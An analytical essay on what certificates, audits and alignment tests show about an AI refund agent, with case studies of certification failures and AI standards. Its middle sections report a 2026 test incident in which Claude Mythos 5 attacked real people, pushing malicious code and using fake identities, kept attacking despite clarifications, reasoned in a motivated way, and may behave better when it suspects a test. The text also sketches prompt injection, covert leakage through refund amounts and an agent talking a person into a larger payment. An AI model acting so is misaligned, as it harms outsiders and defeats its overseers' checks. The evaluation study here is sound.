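The refund agent has this problem every time it opens an email, because it reads text that any stranger could have written and then writes to the payment system. In one version of Biba's model, a user's integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing the user has read. Under that rule, the agent would lose the right to issue refunds as soon as it opened its first customer email. The company could avoid this by having the agent pass only an order number to separate software, which would look up the order and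 decide the refund. That would be safer, but less useful to a shop that wants the agent to judge complaints.

Integrity in Biba's sense is also weaker than alignment. The rules restrict who may change the payment records, but they don't prevent a fully trusted employee or agent from entering the wrong amount.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent replies to a customer and includes another customer's address. It used its own email account and stayed within a boundary that lets it email only people who have contacted the shop, but the confidentiality claim is still false. Whether the alignment claim is false depends on how often this happens. A model trying to leak information could also do it more subtly by encoding it in the cents of each refund, much like Lampson's example of a program that leaks data through its bill. The agent can't leak information this way if the order record sets the exact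 amount and the agent can't change it.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a customer's email contains a false notice, in hidden text, that the shop now gives refunds without proof of purchase. The model treats the notice as real and pays. It may have been trying to follow the shop's policy, so some people would call this a security failure and say that the model is aligned. By the definitions in the table, the payment counts against the alignment claim, because the claim covers hostile emails. A company could exclude the payment by limiting the claim to honest emails, but that narrower claim is of little use to a shop whose agent reads mail from strangers. The containment claim doesn't depend on this dispute, because a $50 limit applies whether the model is deceived or malicious.

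If a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, the claim that the weights are confidential becomes false. The customers' emails may still be secret if the company stores them elsewhere. The refund company's payment limits still apply to its own agent, but not to the copy on the thief's computers. At first the copy has the same tendencies as the original, but the thief can train it further, and the developer's alignment tests then no longer apply to it. Protecting the weights well is valuable for this reason, but it gives the shop owner no evidence that the agent pays the right people.

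A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the person who operates the machine. The processor can also sign a digital fingerprint of the code it loaded, so that a remote customer can check which code ran. Chipmakers call this remote attestation. Suppose an AI agent that reads emails and issues refunds runs in an enclave. If the customer trusts the chip, attestation is good evidence that the operator cannot read the emails inside the enclave and has not swapped the software. The approved software might still send the emails to someone else, so somebody has to inspect what it does. The agent could also issue wrong refunds. Attestation can, however, make alignment evidence more useful, because if the fingerprint includes the model's weights, the customer can check that the model an evaluator tested is the one now handling refunds.

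### The July 2026 test incident

The distinction between containment and alignment became important in July 2026, when AISI was measuring how well AI agents could attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI says it tested seven models in 122 runs, inside virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet. It also ran the models without the developers' cyber filters, which normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

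In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

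AISI says that no model escaped from its test environment. The boundary around AISI's other systems held, but this is limited evidence of its strength because AISI found no agent that tried to break through it. No technical boundary separated the agents from the people they targeted, so a claim that the agents could not affect anyone on the internet would have been false even before the first run.

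The only limits were in the agents' instructions, which had defects. AISI had not specifically told the agents not to misuse the internet or deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that the only solutions were outside the permitted scope. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack the part of the network its instructions had put off limits. These defects explain only some of the behavior, because AISI also saw agents exceed their scope when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

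In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to the tendency to treat incidents that several companies disclosed in the same period as one problem. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, whereas earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had an accidental internet connection, and AISI had turned the connection on deliberately. Martin sees the lack of monitoring as their common failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* confirms the contrast with OpenAI, whose models broke out of an isolated test environment and then reached another company's systems.

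These differences affect what each organization has to fix. OpenAI needed a stronger boundary, while AISI first needed to decide to have one, and has since said it will require testers to justify internet access. Neither change would make a model less willing to attack strangers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the company's own incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and, separately, to two alignment issues: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

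### What the replays tested

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack might have been an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access.

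An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. They also asked the models directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

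Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs, so a direct prohibition helped a great deal but did not reliably stop the attack.

The honest-mistake explanation looks weak after this. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that when they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task, which was that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers take this as evidence of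 motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that they don't know enough about Mythos 5's training to establish the cause.

Most of the other models in the comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An assessor who relied on interviewing Mythos 5 could have recorded mostly correct answers and concluded that it would leave the maintainer alone.

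The researchers then checked whether the problem extended beyond this one incident. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the permitted scope. They also looked at the reasons models gave when they held back:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
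| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, which is weak evidence of good intentions. It might attack if doing so were easier. The result for Opus 5.5 looks better because the model mostly cited scope or harm as its reason for holding back.

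### Why fewer attacks do not settle the alignment claim

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Better training could explain it, but the newer models' written reasoning also referred much more often to the possibility of being in an alignment test, which came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

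The problem is easier to see if the overall attack rate is split in two. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test:

overall rate = *p* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *p*) × (rate when it does not)

A buyer mostly cares how often a model attacks when it does not suspect a test. In an invented example, a new model attacks in 1 of 100 runs, so the evaluator's headline figure is 1%. The model suspects a test in 90 of those runs and never attacks in them. Its attack rate in the other 10 runs is therefore 10%. If it had suspected a test in all 100 runs, the results would contain no direct evidence about how it behaves when it does not suspect one.

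Nobody knows *p* exactly. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, and asking it afterward may suggest the idea to it. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise, its answers identified one 45% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate might overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers still count such attacks as important evidence because the attacks were outside the model's instructions, and because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated.

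In its assessment of separate incidents in its own testing, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and suggested that updated training was responsible. It offered some evidence for this hypothesis but found no single root cause. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

In tests of whether Claude models would undermine safety research, AISI similarly could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized an evaluation. Awareness of being tested also appears to be rising. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic published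 little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

The fall from 60% to almost zero probably reflects some real improvement, especially since the newer models tend to give the right reasons for holding back. But a model that suspects its alignment is being tested would have cause to give the same reasons. Researchers could learn more by varying how much a scenario looks like a test while keeping the opportunity to attack the same. If the attack rate stayed low as suspicion fell, the case for better alignment would be much stronger.

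### Agents that already have access

Many security tests ask whether an outsider can get in. They have limited relevance to an agent that is already inside, for the following reasons:

1. A test of outsiders' access measures whether someone without valid credentials can reach a system.
2. The refund agent has valid credentials for the shop's mailbox and payment system, because it can't do its job without them.
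3. The agent can do harm with those credentials, such as paying the wrong person, without taking any of the steps the test looks for.
4. The company would therefore pass the test about as easily with an agent that misuses its access as with one that doesn't.

It follows that a pass is little evidence about how the agent will use its access.

The second premise is true of the refund agent but not of every agent. An agent that only drafts replies for an employee to send has much less to misuse. Older security research supports the third premise. Lampson's two dangers remain after all unauthorized access has stopped. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* similarly points out that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need covert channels to compromise highly classified data. More recently, agents in AISI's test reached real people through internet access that AISI had given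 them.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. An outsider who breaks into the company could rewrite the refund policy that the agent follows, so keeping outsiders out removes one cause of wrong refunds. The test is therefore little evidence rather than none. Keeping outsiders out doesn't help against prompt injection through customer emails, though, since anyone can email the shop.

A security auditor might object that access controls also restrict insiders. A company can apply the principle of least privilege to the agent too. For example, the agent could have its own account, which can read only one shop's mail and refund no more than $50 per order to the original card. The SOC 2 criteria on access could cover that account just as they cover an employee's.

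The objection is correct, and it narrows the argument. Controls like these limit what the agent can do, and evidence that they work supports a containment claim. But the auditor has to test them from the agent's own account, not just show that a stranger can't log in. That means trying to issue a $51 refund, send a payment to a different card and read another shop's mail, and confirming that the system refuses each attempt.

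Even with a perfect result, the agent can still do harm within its permissions. If the shop gets 300 refund requests a day, the agent could approve all of them at $50 each and give away $15,000 a day without breaking a limit. The company could add a daily cap, but if the cap is below what honest customers are owed, the agent won't be able to pay all their refunds. Within those limits, the shop depends on the model's tendencies or on someone checking its decisions.

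The agent might also get around its limits through people. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 could not approve its own code, so it tried to persuade someone who could. A refund agent with a $50 limit could write to an employee with a $5,000 limit and make a convincing but false case for a larger payment. Lampson's rule was that anything a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined, and here the employee is what the agent calls. For the containment claim to cover such payments, the company would need to limit what the employee can approve on the agent's word, or require the employee to check the order independently before paying.

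## Cases in which a control was credited with protection it did not give

Buyers misread certificates long before AI agents existed, and public records of some older cases show where they went wrong. An operating system, a range of USB drives and a breast implant all had genuine certificates, but people took those certificates as evidence of protection that the assessors had mostly not examined.

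### Windows 2000 and the open internet

On October 29, 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that its Windows 2000 operating system had earned certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The commercial laboratory SAIC evaluated the system. Richard Clarke, who chaired a White House board on critical infrastructure, said in the announcement that the certification gave customers "a higher level of assurance". An analyst at Gartner said certification to such high levels should be a top criterion for all software purchases.

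In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published the same day as the announcement, vice president Mike Nash conceded that a certified product could still have vulnerabilities. But Microsoft did not tell buyers in either the announcement or the interview what kind of attacker the evaluators had assumed.

A buyer had to look at both parts of a Common Criteria result. The protection profile lists the requirements that the product has to meet. The assurance level, from 1 to 7, reflects how thoroughly the evaluators checked that it meets them. Windows 2000 was at level 4. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* explains why the level is useless without the profile. If a buyer needs software that always paints the screen black, a supplier could build software that very reliably paints it red and get that evaluated at level 4.

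Microsoft's profile was the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The NSA, a US intelligence agency that also works on protecting government systems, wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It did not intend the profile for places that face determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. The profile also contains these assumptions:

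- Administrators are competent, and are neither careless nor hostile.
- Authorized users cooperate.
- Any other system that the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules.

An office computer breaks the last assumption as soon as it connects to a stranger's website.

The record is mixed on whether the evaluation assumed friendly users, which is the point critics usually concentrate on. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US government scheme that supervised the laboratory, describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment", but adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the security controls. So the evaluators had apparently considered a misbehaving employee. The assumption about the network is much clearer, because the NSA and NIAP both require every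 connected machine to belong to a single management domain.

In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in a Windows service that accepts requests from other computers. *CERT Advisory CA-2003-20 W32/Blaster worm* (2003), published by CERT/CC, a US center that tracks security flaws, lists Windows 2000 among the affected systems. Three days later, CERT/CC added reports to the advisory that some machines could not stay connected long enough to download the patch.

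Blaster did not prove the certificate false, because the evaluators had never considered traffic from a stranger's infected computer. Also, CERT/CC's list covers Windows 2000 in general, while NIAP's report covers specific editions with specific updates installed. The mistake was about the threat model, meaning who or what could cause harm, by what access, and to whom. A buyer who connected Windows 2000 directly to the internet because it was certified was relying on evidence about a closed, well-run network.

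Shapiro also complained that a level 4 evaluation mostly checks paperwork and doesn't require anyone to examine the software. This looks overstated. According to NIAP, the laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and added its own tests where it thought Microsoft's were missing or inadequate. Shapiro was also developing a competing research system. But even if the complaint were entirely right, more testing would not have helped a buyer who used the product on the internet, because it would only have made the evaluators surer that the product met requirements written for a different environment.

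The buyer probably could not have found a better system by comparing certificates. Shapiro acknowledges that this was the most complete standard profile for operating systems at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems, including Linux, were no better. A buyer who read the profile could still have learned that the network needed separate protection. When Blaster struck, CERT/CC recommended filtering network traffic as well as installing the patch, and a company that already filtered traffic from untrusted sources would have been much less exposed.

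### Encrypted USB drives that opened without the password

FIPS 140-2 was a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle the keys. Independent laboratories tested modules against it, and the US standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner issued the certificates. US government bodies that needed to encrypt data had to buy validated products.

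In late 2009, the German security firm SySS found a way to read certain encrypted USB drives without the password. In SySS's *Kryptografisch sicher?*, the firm announced that it had cracked a FIPS-certified drive from SanDisk. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists two SanDisk models and one Verbatim model with certificates among the affected products. The attack worked as follows:

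1. The owner types a password into a program that runs on the computer, not on the drive.
2. The program checks the password. If it is correct, the program sends the drive a string of characters that unlocks the data.
3. The string is the same every time, for every drive of that type, whatever password the owner chose.
4. SySS wrote a tool that changed the program in the computer's memory, so that it sent the string after any password at all.

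SySS did not have to break the encryption, which used the standard algorithm AES with a 256-bit key. Anyone who found a drive could get past the encryption with just the tool.

*FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) discusses USB drives that were cracked despite being certified at Level 2. NIST's initial analysis was that the fault lay in "the software authorizing decryption, rather than the cryptographic module certified by NIST". If so, buyers had treated evidence about the module as evidence about the authorization software. Schneier describes their reasoning as "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure." He says a Level 2 certificate means only that a product uses certain good algorithms and has some resistance to tampering. He puts much of the blame on marketing departments, which encourage customers to treat conformance to a standard as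 security.

The certification documents partly support NIST. SanDisk's *S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller Security Policy* (2008), which probably describes the controller in the affected drives, defines the validated module as a controller chip, a small memory chip and the connection between them, which excludes the password program on the computer. Three months before the flaw became public, the Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) on the same SanDisk product line also limited the physical scope of the evaluation to the drive's circuitry.

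But SanDisk's policy also lists checking the password as one of the module's own functions. It even calculates how well this resists guessing. A password of four characters, each drawn from 62 letters and digits, has

62⁴ = 14,776,336

possible values. The drive locks after at most 100 wrong attempts, so an attacker who guesses at random has at best about a 1 in 148,000 chance of getting in. That calculation is sound, but an attacker with SySS's tool doesn't have to guess.

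Public vulnerability records also attribute part of the flaw to the drives. According to MITRE's *CVE-2010-0227* (2010), Verbatim's drives relied on a program on the computer to check passwords instead of checking them in the device's hardware. *CVE-2010-0228*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), records that the same drives used a fixed 256-bit key to give access to their contents, so a drive would open for anyone who sent that key, whether or not they knew the password.

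NIST's explanation therefore seems too generous. The program made the decision, but the drive accepted it without any proof that the owner had typed the right password. A customer who read SanDisk's policy to the end would have found password authentication listed as part of the validated module and had good reason to rely on it. For that customer, the problem was a weakness in the assessment. Schneier's criticism applies to the much larger number of buyers who saw only "FIPS" on the packaging.

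SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston, which had also sold vulnerable drives, issued software updates. NIST began considering changes to its process and had not revoked the certificates as of early January 2010.

A later policy, SanDisk's *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy*, excludes the files on the part of the drive that appears to the computer as a CD, where such drives usually keep their login program, because SanDisk says those files cannot compromise the module's security. That is true only if the drive itself checks the password. An assessor can reasonably leave a component out of scope, but only after asking whether it can make the components in scope do something harmful. The refund company has the same problem if an accountant tests only its payment software, and that software pays whatever an untested program marks as approved.

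### PIP breast implants

In December 2008, a German woman received breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010, French regulators found that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The woman had hers removed in 2012. By then PIP was bankrupt, and she sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had assessed PIP, for €40,000.

Manufacturers could sell implants in the European Union only with a CE mark, which for high-risk devices required an outside assessor, called a notified body. PIP had chosen a route in which the assessor reviews a file on the product's design and approves the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting the product. PIP's assessor, TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It did not examine PIP's business records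 or order tests of the implants.

PIP's employees deceived its assessor, TÜV Rheinland, by hiding the industrial silicone before visits and showing paperwork for the approved gel. In 2013 a French court convicted the company's founder of fraud. The patient argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the scheme by comparing PIP's delivery notes and invoices with its production, which would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved silicone for the implants it sold.

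The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required of TÜV Rheinland. In its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's role was meant to protect the people who receive the devices, but that national law determined whether they could claim damages.

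Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the woman's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a separate case in 2021.

The patients may have been mistaken about what TÜV Rheinland had assessed. It had assessed a factory's procedures and a design on paper, but they relied on it for assurance about the contents of their implants. A shop owner makes the same mistake by reading a company's ISO 27001 certificate as a certificate for the company's AI agent.

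It is hard to blame the patients, because they never saw the scope of TÜV Rheinland's assessment and few could have interpreted it. To protect patients, the law required the assessor's approval before the implants could be sold. In a system like this, telling people to read certificates more carefully achieves very little. Someone has to examine the product, at least when there are signs of trouble.

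The fraud also makes PIP a less clear example than Windows 2000. PIP staged part of the quality system that TÜV Rheinland approved, so the certificate was a poor guide even to the factory's procedures. A chemical test of an implant taken off the shelf would have shown what was in it, whatever PIP's employees had hidden. In 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and check product samples.

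### Delve and the report that nobody fails

Reading the scope helps only if the assessor did the work. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleges that hundreds of companies held SOC 2 reports for which nobody had done that work. The anonymous author, who worked for a former or current client of the compliance software company Delve, accuses the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them.

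The author describes buying the service from Delve, which first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. Delve then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. The client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any compliance work. According to the author, the page listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never took place. The software also offered ready-made board minutes, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks, which the client only had to accept.

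A post alleges that Delve produced auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that accounting firms signed them without independent checks. Its author began investigating after a few hundred clients were told by email that Delve had left their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. By the accusers' count, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical.

Delve's founders have publicly denied the claims, and the author reports that its leaders also "flat-out denied everything" when clients asked. The author is anonymous and plainly angry, and worked with other dissatisfied clients. But the author also admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it lacked the time to rewrite them. The post links to the leaked material, so others can check some of the claims.

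The count of 493 is less conclusive than it sounds, because SOC 2 reports should resemble each other somewhat. Every accountant uses the AICPA's criteria and similar wording for a clean opinion. It would be far more damaging if companies with different products also had the same system descriptions, risks and test results. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the conclusions before anyone had examined the evidence, which would mean that no test could have changed the opinion.

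Suppose 80% of companies in some market have good controls. A genuine audit passes 95% of the good companies and, because auditors work with samples and make mistakes, 20% of the bad ones. The chance that a company with a clean report has good controls is then

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 95%.

If an auditor passes everyone, the chance stays at 80%, as it was before the buyer saw the report. These numbers are invented, but the post's author reports being told that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. Delve may have meant this to be reassuring, but if nobody fails, a clean report doesn't help a buyer tell which clients have good controls.

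If the allegations are true, this is fabrication, and a customer could have read every page without finding the problem, because such a report might describe the right system, period and categories. The Windows buyer could have learned about the network assumption from a public document, but customers of Delve's clients would have needed several reports to compare, or some evidence of what the accountant had done.

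### What the accounting profession did about template reports

Accountants had warned about copied reports before the Delve posts appeared. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported that dozens of software vendors were selling tools for SOC examinations, and that some promised results in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign an opinion. Some had built networks of accountants, often small firms, to sign their customers' reports, and their marketing alluded to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said of one such firm's reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

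The tools can also improve an audit, because an accountant who connects one to a client's systems can collect evidence directly instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. The working group's members object to the commercial pressure around the tools. An accountant who depends on a vendor for clients has a reason to meet the vendor's deadlines and avoid unfavorable findings, especially if the vendor has already promised customers a good result. Sean Linton, who chairs the group, noted that an accountant can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on the accountant's behalf.

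The AICPA has responded mainly through peer review, in which accountants from one firm inspect another's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, reviewers were told in a May 2026 alert to find out how a firm uses outside SOC platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. A firm that fails to follow the standards may have to revise its quality system or have an outsider review its finished work. Under a separate program, specialists check the peer reviewers' judgments.

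How likely are reviewers to expose copying when they compare about five of a firm's engagements? A reviewer needs at least two copies in the sample to notice that they match. If a share *c* of a firm's reports come from one template and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of getting two or more is

1 − (1 − *c*)⁵ − 5*c*(1 − *c*)⁴.

If a reviewer picks five of a firm's reports at random, the chance that at least two are copies is about 81% when the firm copies half its reports, but only about 8% when it copies a tenth. If almost all the reports came from one template, as the posts allege of Delve's clients, almost any five would reveal it. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing the fastest engagements instead of picking at random, and checking timelines should help them find those.

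Peer review will probably catch the worst of the firms that issue template reports, but it may miss a firm that cuts corners only for some clients. It also happens after customers have received the reports. In the meantime, Linton suggests that clients ask whether a report seems tailored to the system and whether the tests suit the controls. A shop owner could ask the same about the refund company's report. If it describes risks that any software company has and never mentions payments, the accountant may not have thought much about the refund company in particular.

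### Do certificates predict outcomes?

A shop owner might not know what SOC 2 covers and still be right to trust companies that have it, if those companies turn out to be safer. Because most buyers never read the report, this is the best argument for paying attention to the badge.

The economist Benjamin Edelman tested website seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites, mainly on the condition that they publish a privacy policy and follow it. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal among more than 500,000 that customers of a US internet provider had visited. He identified untrustworthy sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded programs from sites to look for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam followed.

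SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Visitors who took the seal as a good sign were therefore worse off than those who had never heard of TRUSTe. The seal was only a weak sign that a site was untrustworthy, since about 95% of the sites that had one were fine.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a great deal and so will be keener to buy one that is easy to get. Edelman found that a rival seal from BBBOnLine, which was stricter about whom it accepted, went to sites slightly more trustworthy than average. This suggests that seals attract dubious sites when the issuer rarely turns anyone away, rather than in general.

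The comparison can't show that the seal made any site worse, because the sites chose whether to apply. It also measures the seal against an outcome the seal wasn't mainly meant to address, since a site could fully follow its published privacy policy and still distribute spyware. That is a fair defense of TRUSTe, but it doesn't support the badge defender's argument that buyers need not care what the criteria cover.

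Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, looks much better. It requires five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control, and malware protection. The requirements are fairly specific. For instance, a company has to install updates for serious flaws within 14 days. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the company's answers to a questionnaire. A higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

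The UK government reports that organizations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. An effect that large is unlikely to be chance if it is based on a reasonable number of claims, and it is plausible because many common attacks exploit missing updates and weak access controls.

Selection could still account for much of the difference, because firms that volunteer for a security scheme probably already cared about security. The headline percentage comes without the number of claims behind it, or a comparison of firms of the same size in the same industry. Small UK firms that certify their whole organization can also get cyber insurance included with the certificate. Some may forget they have it, or suffer losses too small to be worth a claim, which would reduce claims without reducing attacks.

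If certified firms claim less, an insurer can charge them less without knowing whether the controls or selection explains the difference. Anyone who wants to use the certificate to make firms safer, or who plans to require it, does need to know. If a large customer makes all its suppliers get certified, the careless ones will join the careful ones, and whatever part of the 92% came from selection will shrink. Researchers could estimate how much is due to the controls by offering free certification to a random half of interested firms and comparing losses in the two groups a year or two later.

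Edelman's result and the insurance figure are compatible. TRUSTe mostly required sites to keep promises they had written themselves, and it rarely rejected one. Cyber Essentials requires specific controls against specific attacks, and the insurers counted losses that those controls could plausibly prevent. SOC 2 is between the two, since its criteria are demanding but depend heavily on the company's own commitments. Assuming that the 92% figure applies to SOC 2 would be a mistake, and applying it to an agent's wrong refunds would be a bigger one, since a cyber insurer might never receive claims for them.

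## What the AI-specific certificates test

The refund company could also buy an AI-specific certificate. Most of these certification schemes examine how a company manages its AI and leave the testing to the company. They don't require an outsider to test the agent, though a shop owner might expect any such certificate to mean that one had.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organization

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems. It works much like ISO 27001, in that the company chooses the scope and controls and an outside certification body audits it every year. Sensiba, a firm that audits against several of these standards, reports that the accreditation body ANAB did not accredit its first ISO 42001 certifier until September 2024.

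ISO 42001 covers a wider set of risks than ISO 27001. A company could arguably leave an $80 refund to a stranger out of its ISO 27001 risk assessment, but ISO 42001 requires it to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. A company whose agent pays out money would struggle to justify leaving out wrong payments.

The auditors still don't need to run the agent. Suppose the company requires its engineers to send the agent 500 test emails before each update, and to hold the update back if the agent gets more than five wrong. The auditors can check the records of the last four updates to confirm that someone ran the test, counted the errors and signed off. If the company had set the limit at 50 errors, the auditors could ask why, but they would not set another limit themselves.

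The certificate is therefore indirect evidence at best for a confidentiality, containment or alignment claim. It gives the shop owner some reason to think that people at the company look for problems, but it doesn't show what they found. Schellman, an audit firm that sells the certificate, describes it similarly. Its article *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) says that ISO 42001 addresses how an organization governs AI as a whole, not whether it operates a particular agent responsibly.

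### Why ISO 42001 does not show conformity with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is mostly a product safety law. Its heaviest duties concern AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must manage each such system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible, achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

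If the refund company also sold a tool that screens job applicants, one ISO 42001 certificate could cover the management of both products. The screening tool would be subject to all the duties above. The refund agent would probably not be high-risk, so the company would mainly have to tell customers they were dealing with an AI. The auditors could issue the certificate without measuring whether the screening tool rejects good applicants.

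The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and a company with an ISO 42001 certificate will already have many of the necessary routines. But the certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. That presumption applies only when a company follows a harmonized standard, meaning one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

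ISO 42001 and the Act also treat leftover risk differently. Under ISO 42001, the company decides how much risk to accept based on its own objectives. The Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider can't justify a dangerous system by saying its managers accepted the danger. The PIP implants showed that approval of a manufacturer's procedures can reveal little about the product. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, warns in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that certification under AIUC-1, a standard for agents, does not by itself demonstrate compliance with the Act either.

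### AI controls inside a SOC 2 report

Accountants have been promoting their own AI assurance services. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA on how accountants could provide this assurance, and named PwC among the firms already doing so.

A SOC 2 report can cover AI in two ways. The company can describe controls over its AI as part of its ordinary system, and the accountant can test them under the existing criteria. Or the accountant can also examine the company against additional criteria, in what firms often call a "SOC 2+" report.

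The result can be less informative than it sounds. Suppose the refund company has a control requiring a manager to review the agent's test results before every update. The accountant samples four updates and finds a signed review for each. In the tests for one update, the agent paid 30 of 500 people who were owed nothing, and the manager approved the update anyway. The control operated as described, so the accountant may have no exception to report. If the company had described the control as blocking any update with more than five wrong payments in testing, the accountant would have had to report one.

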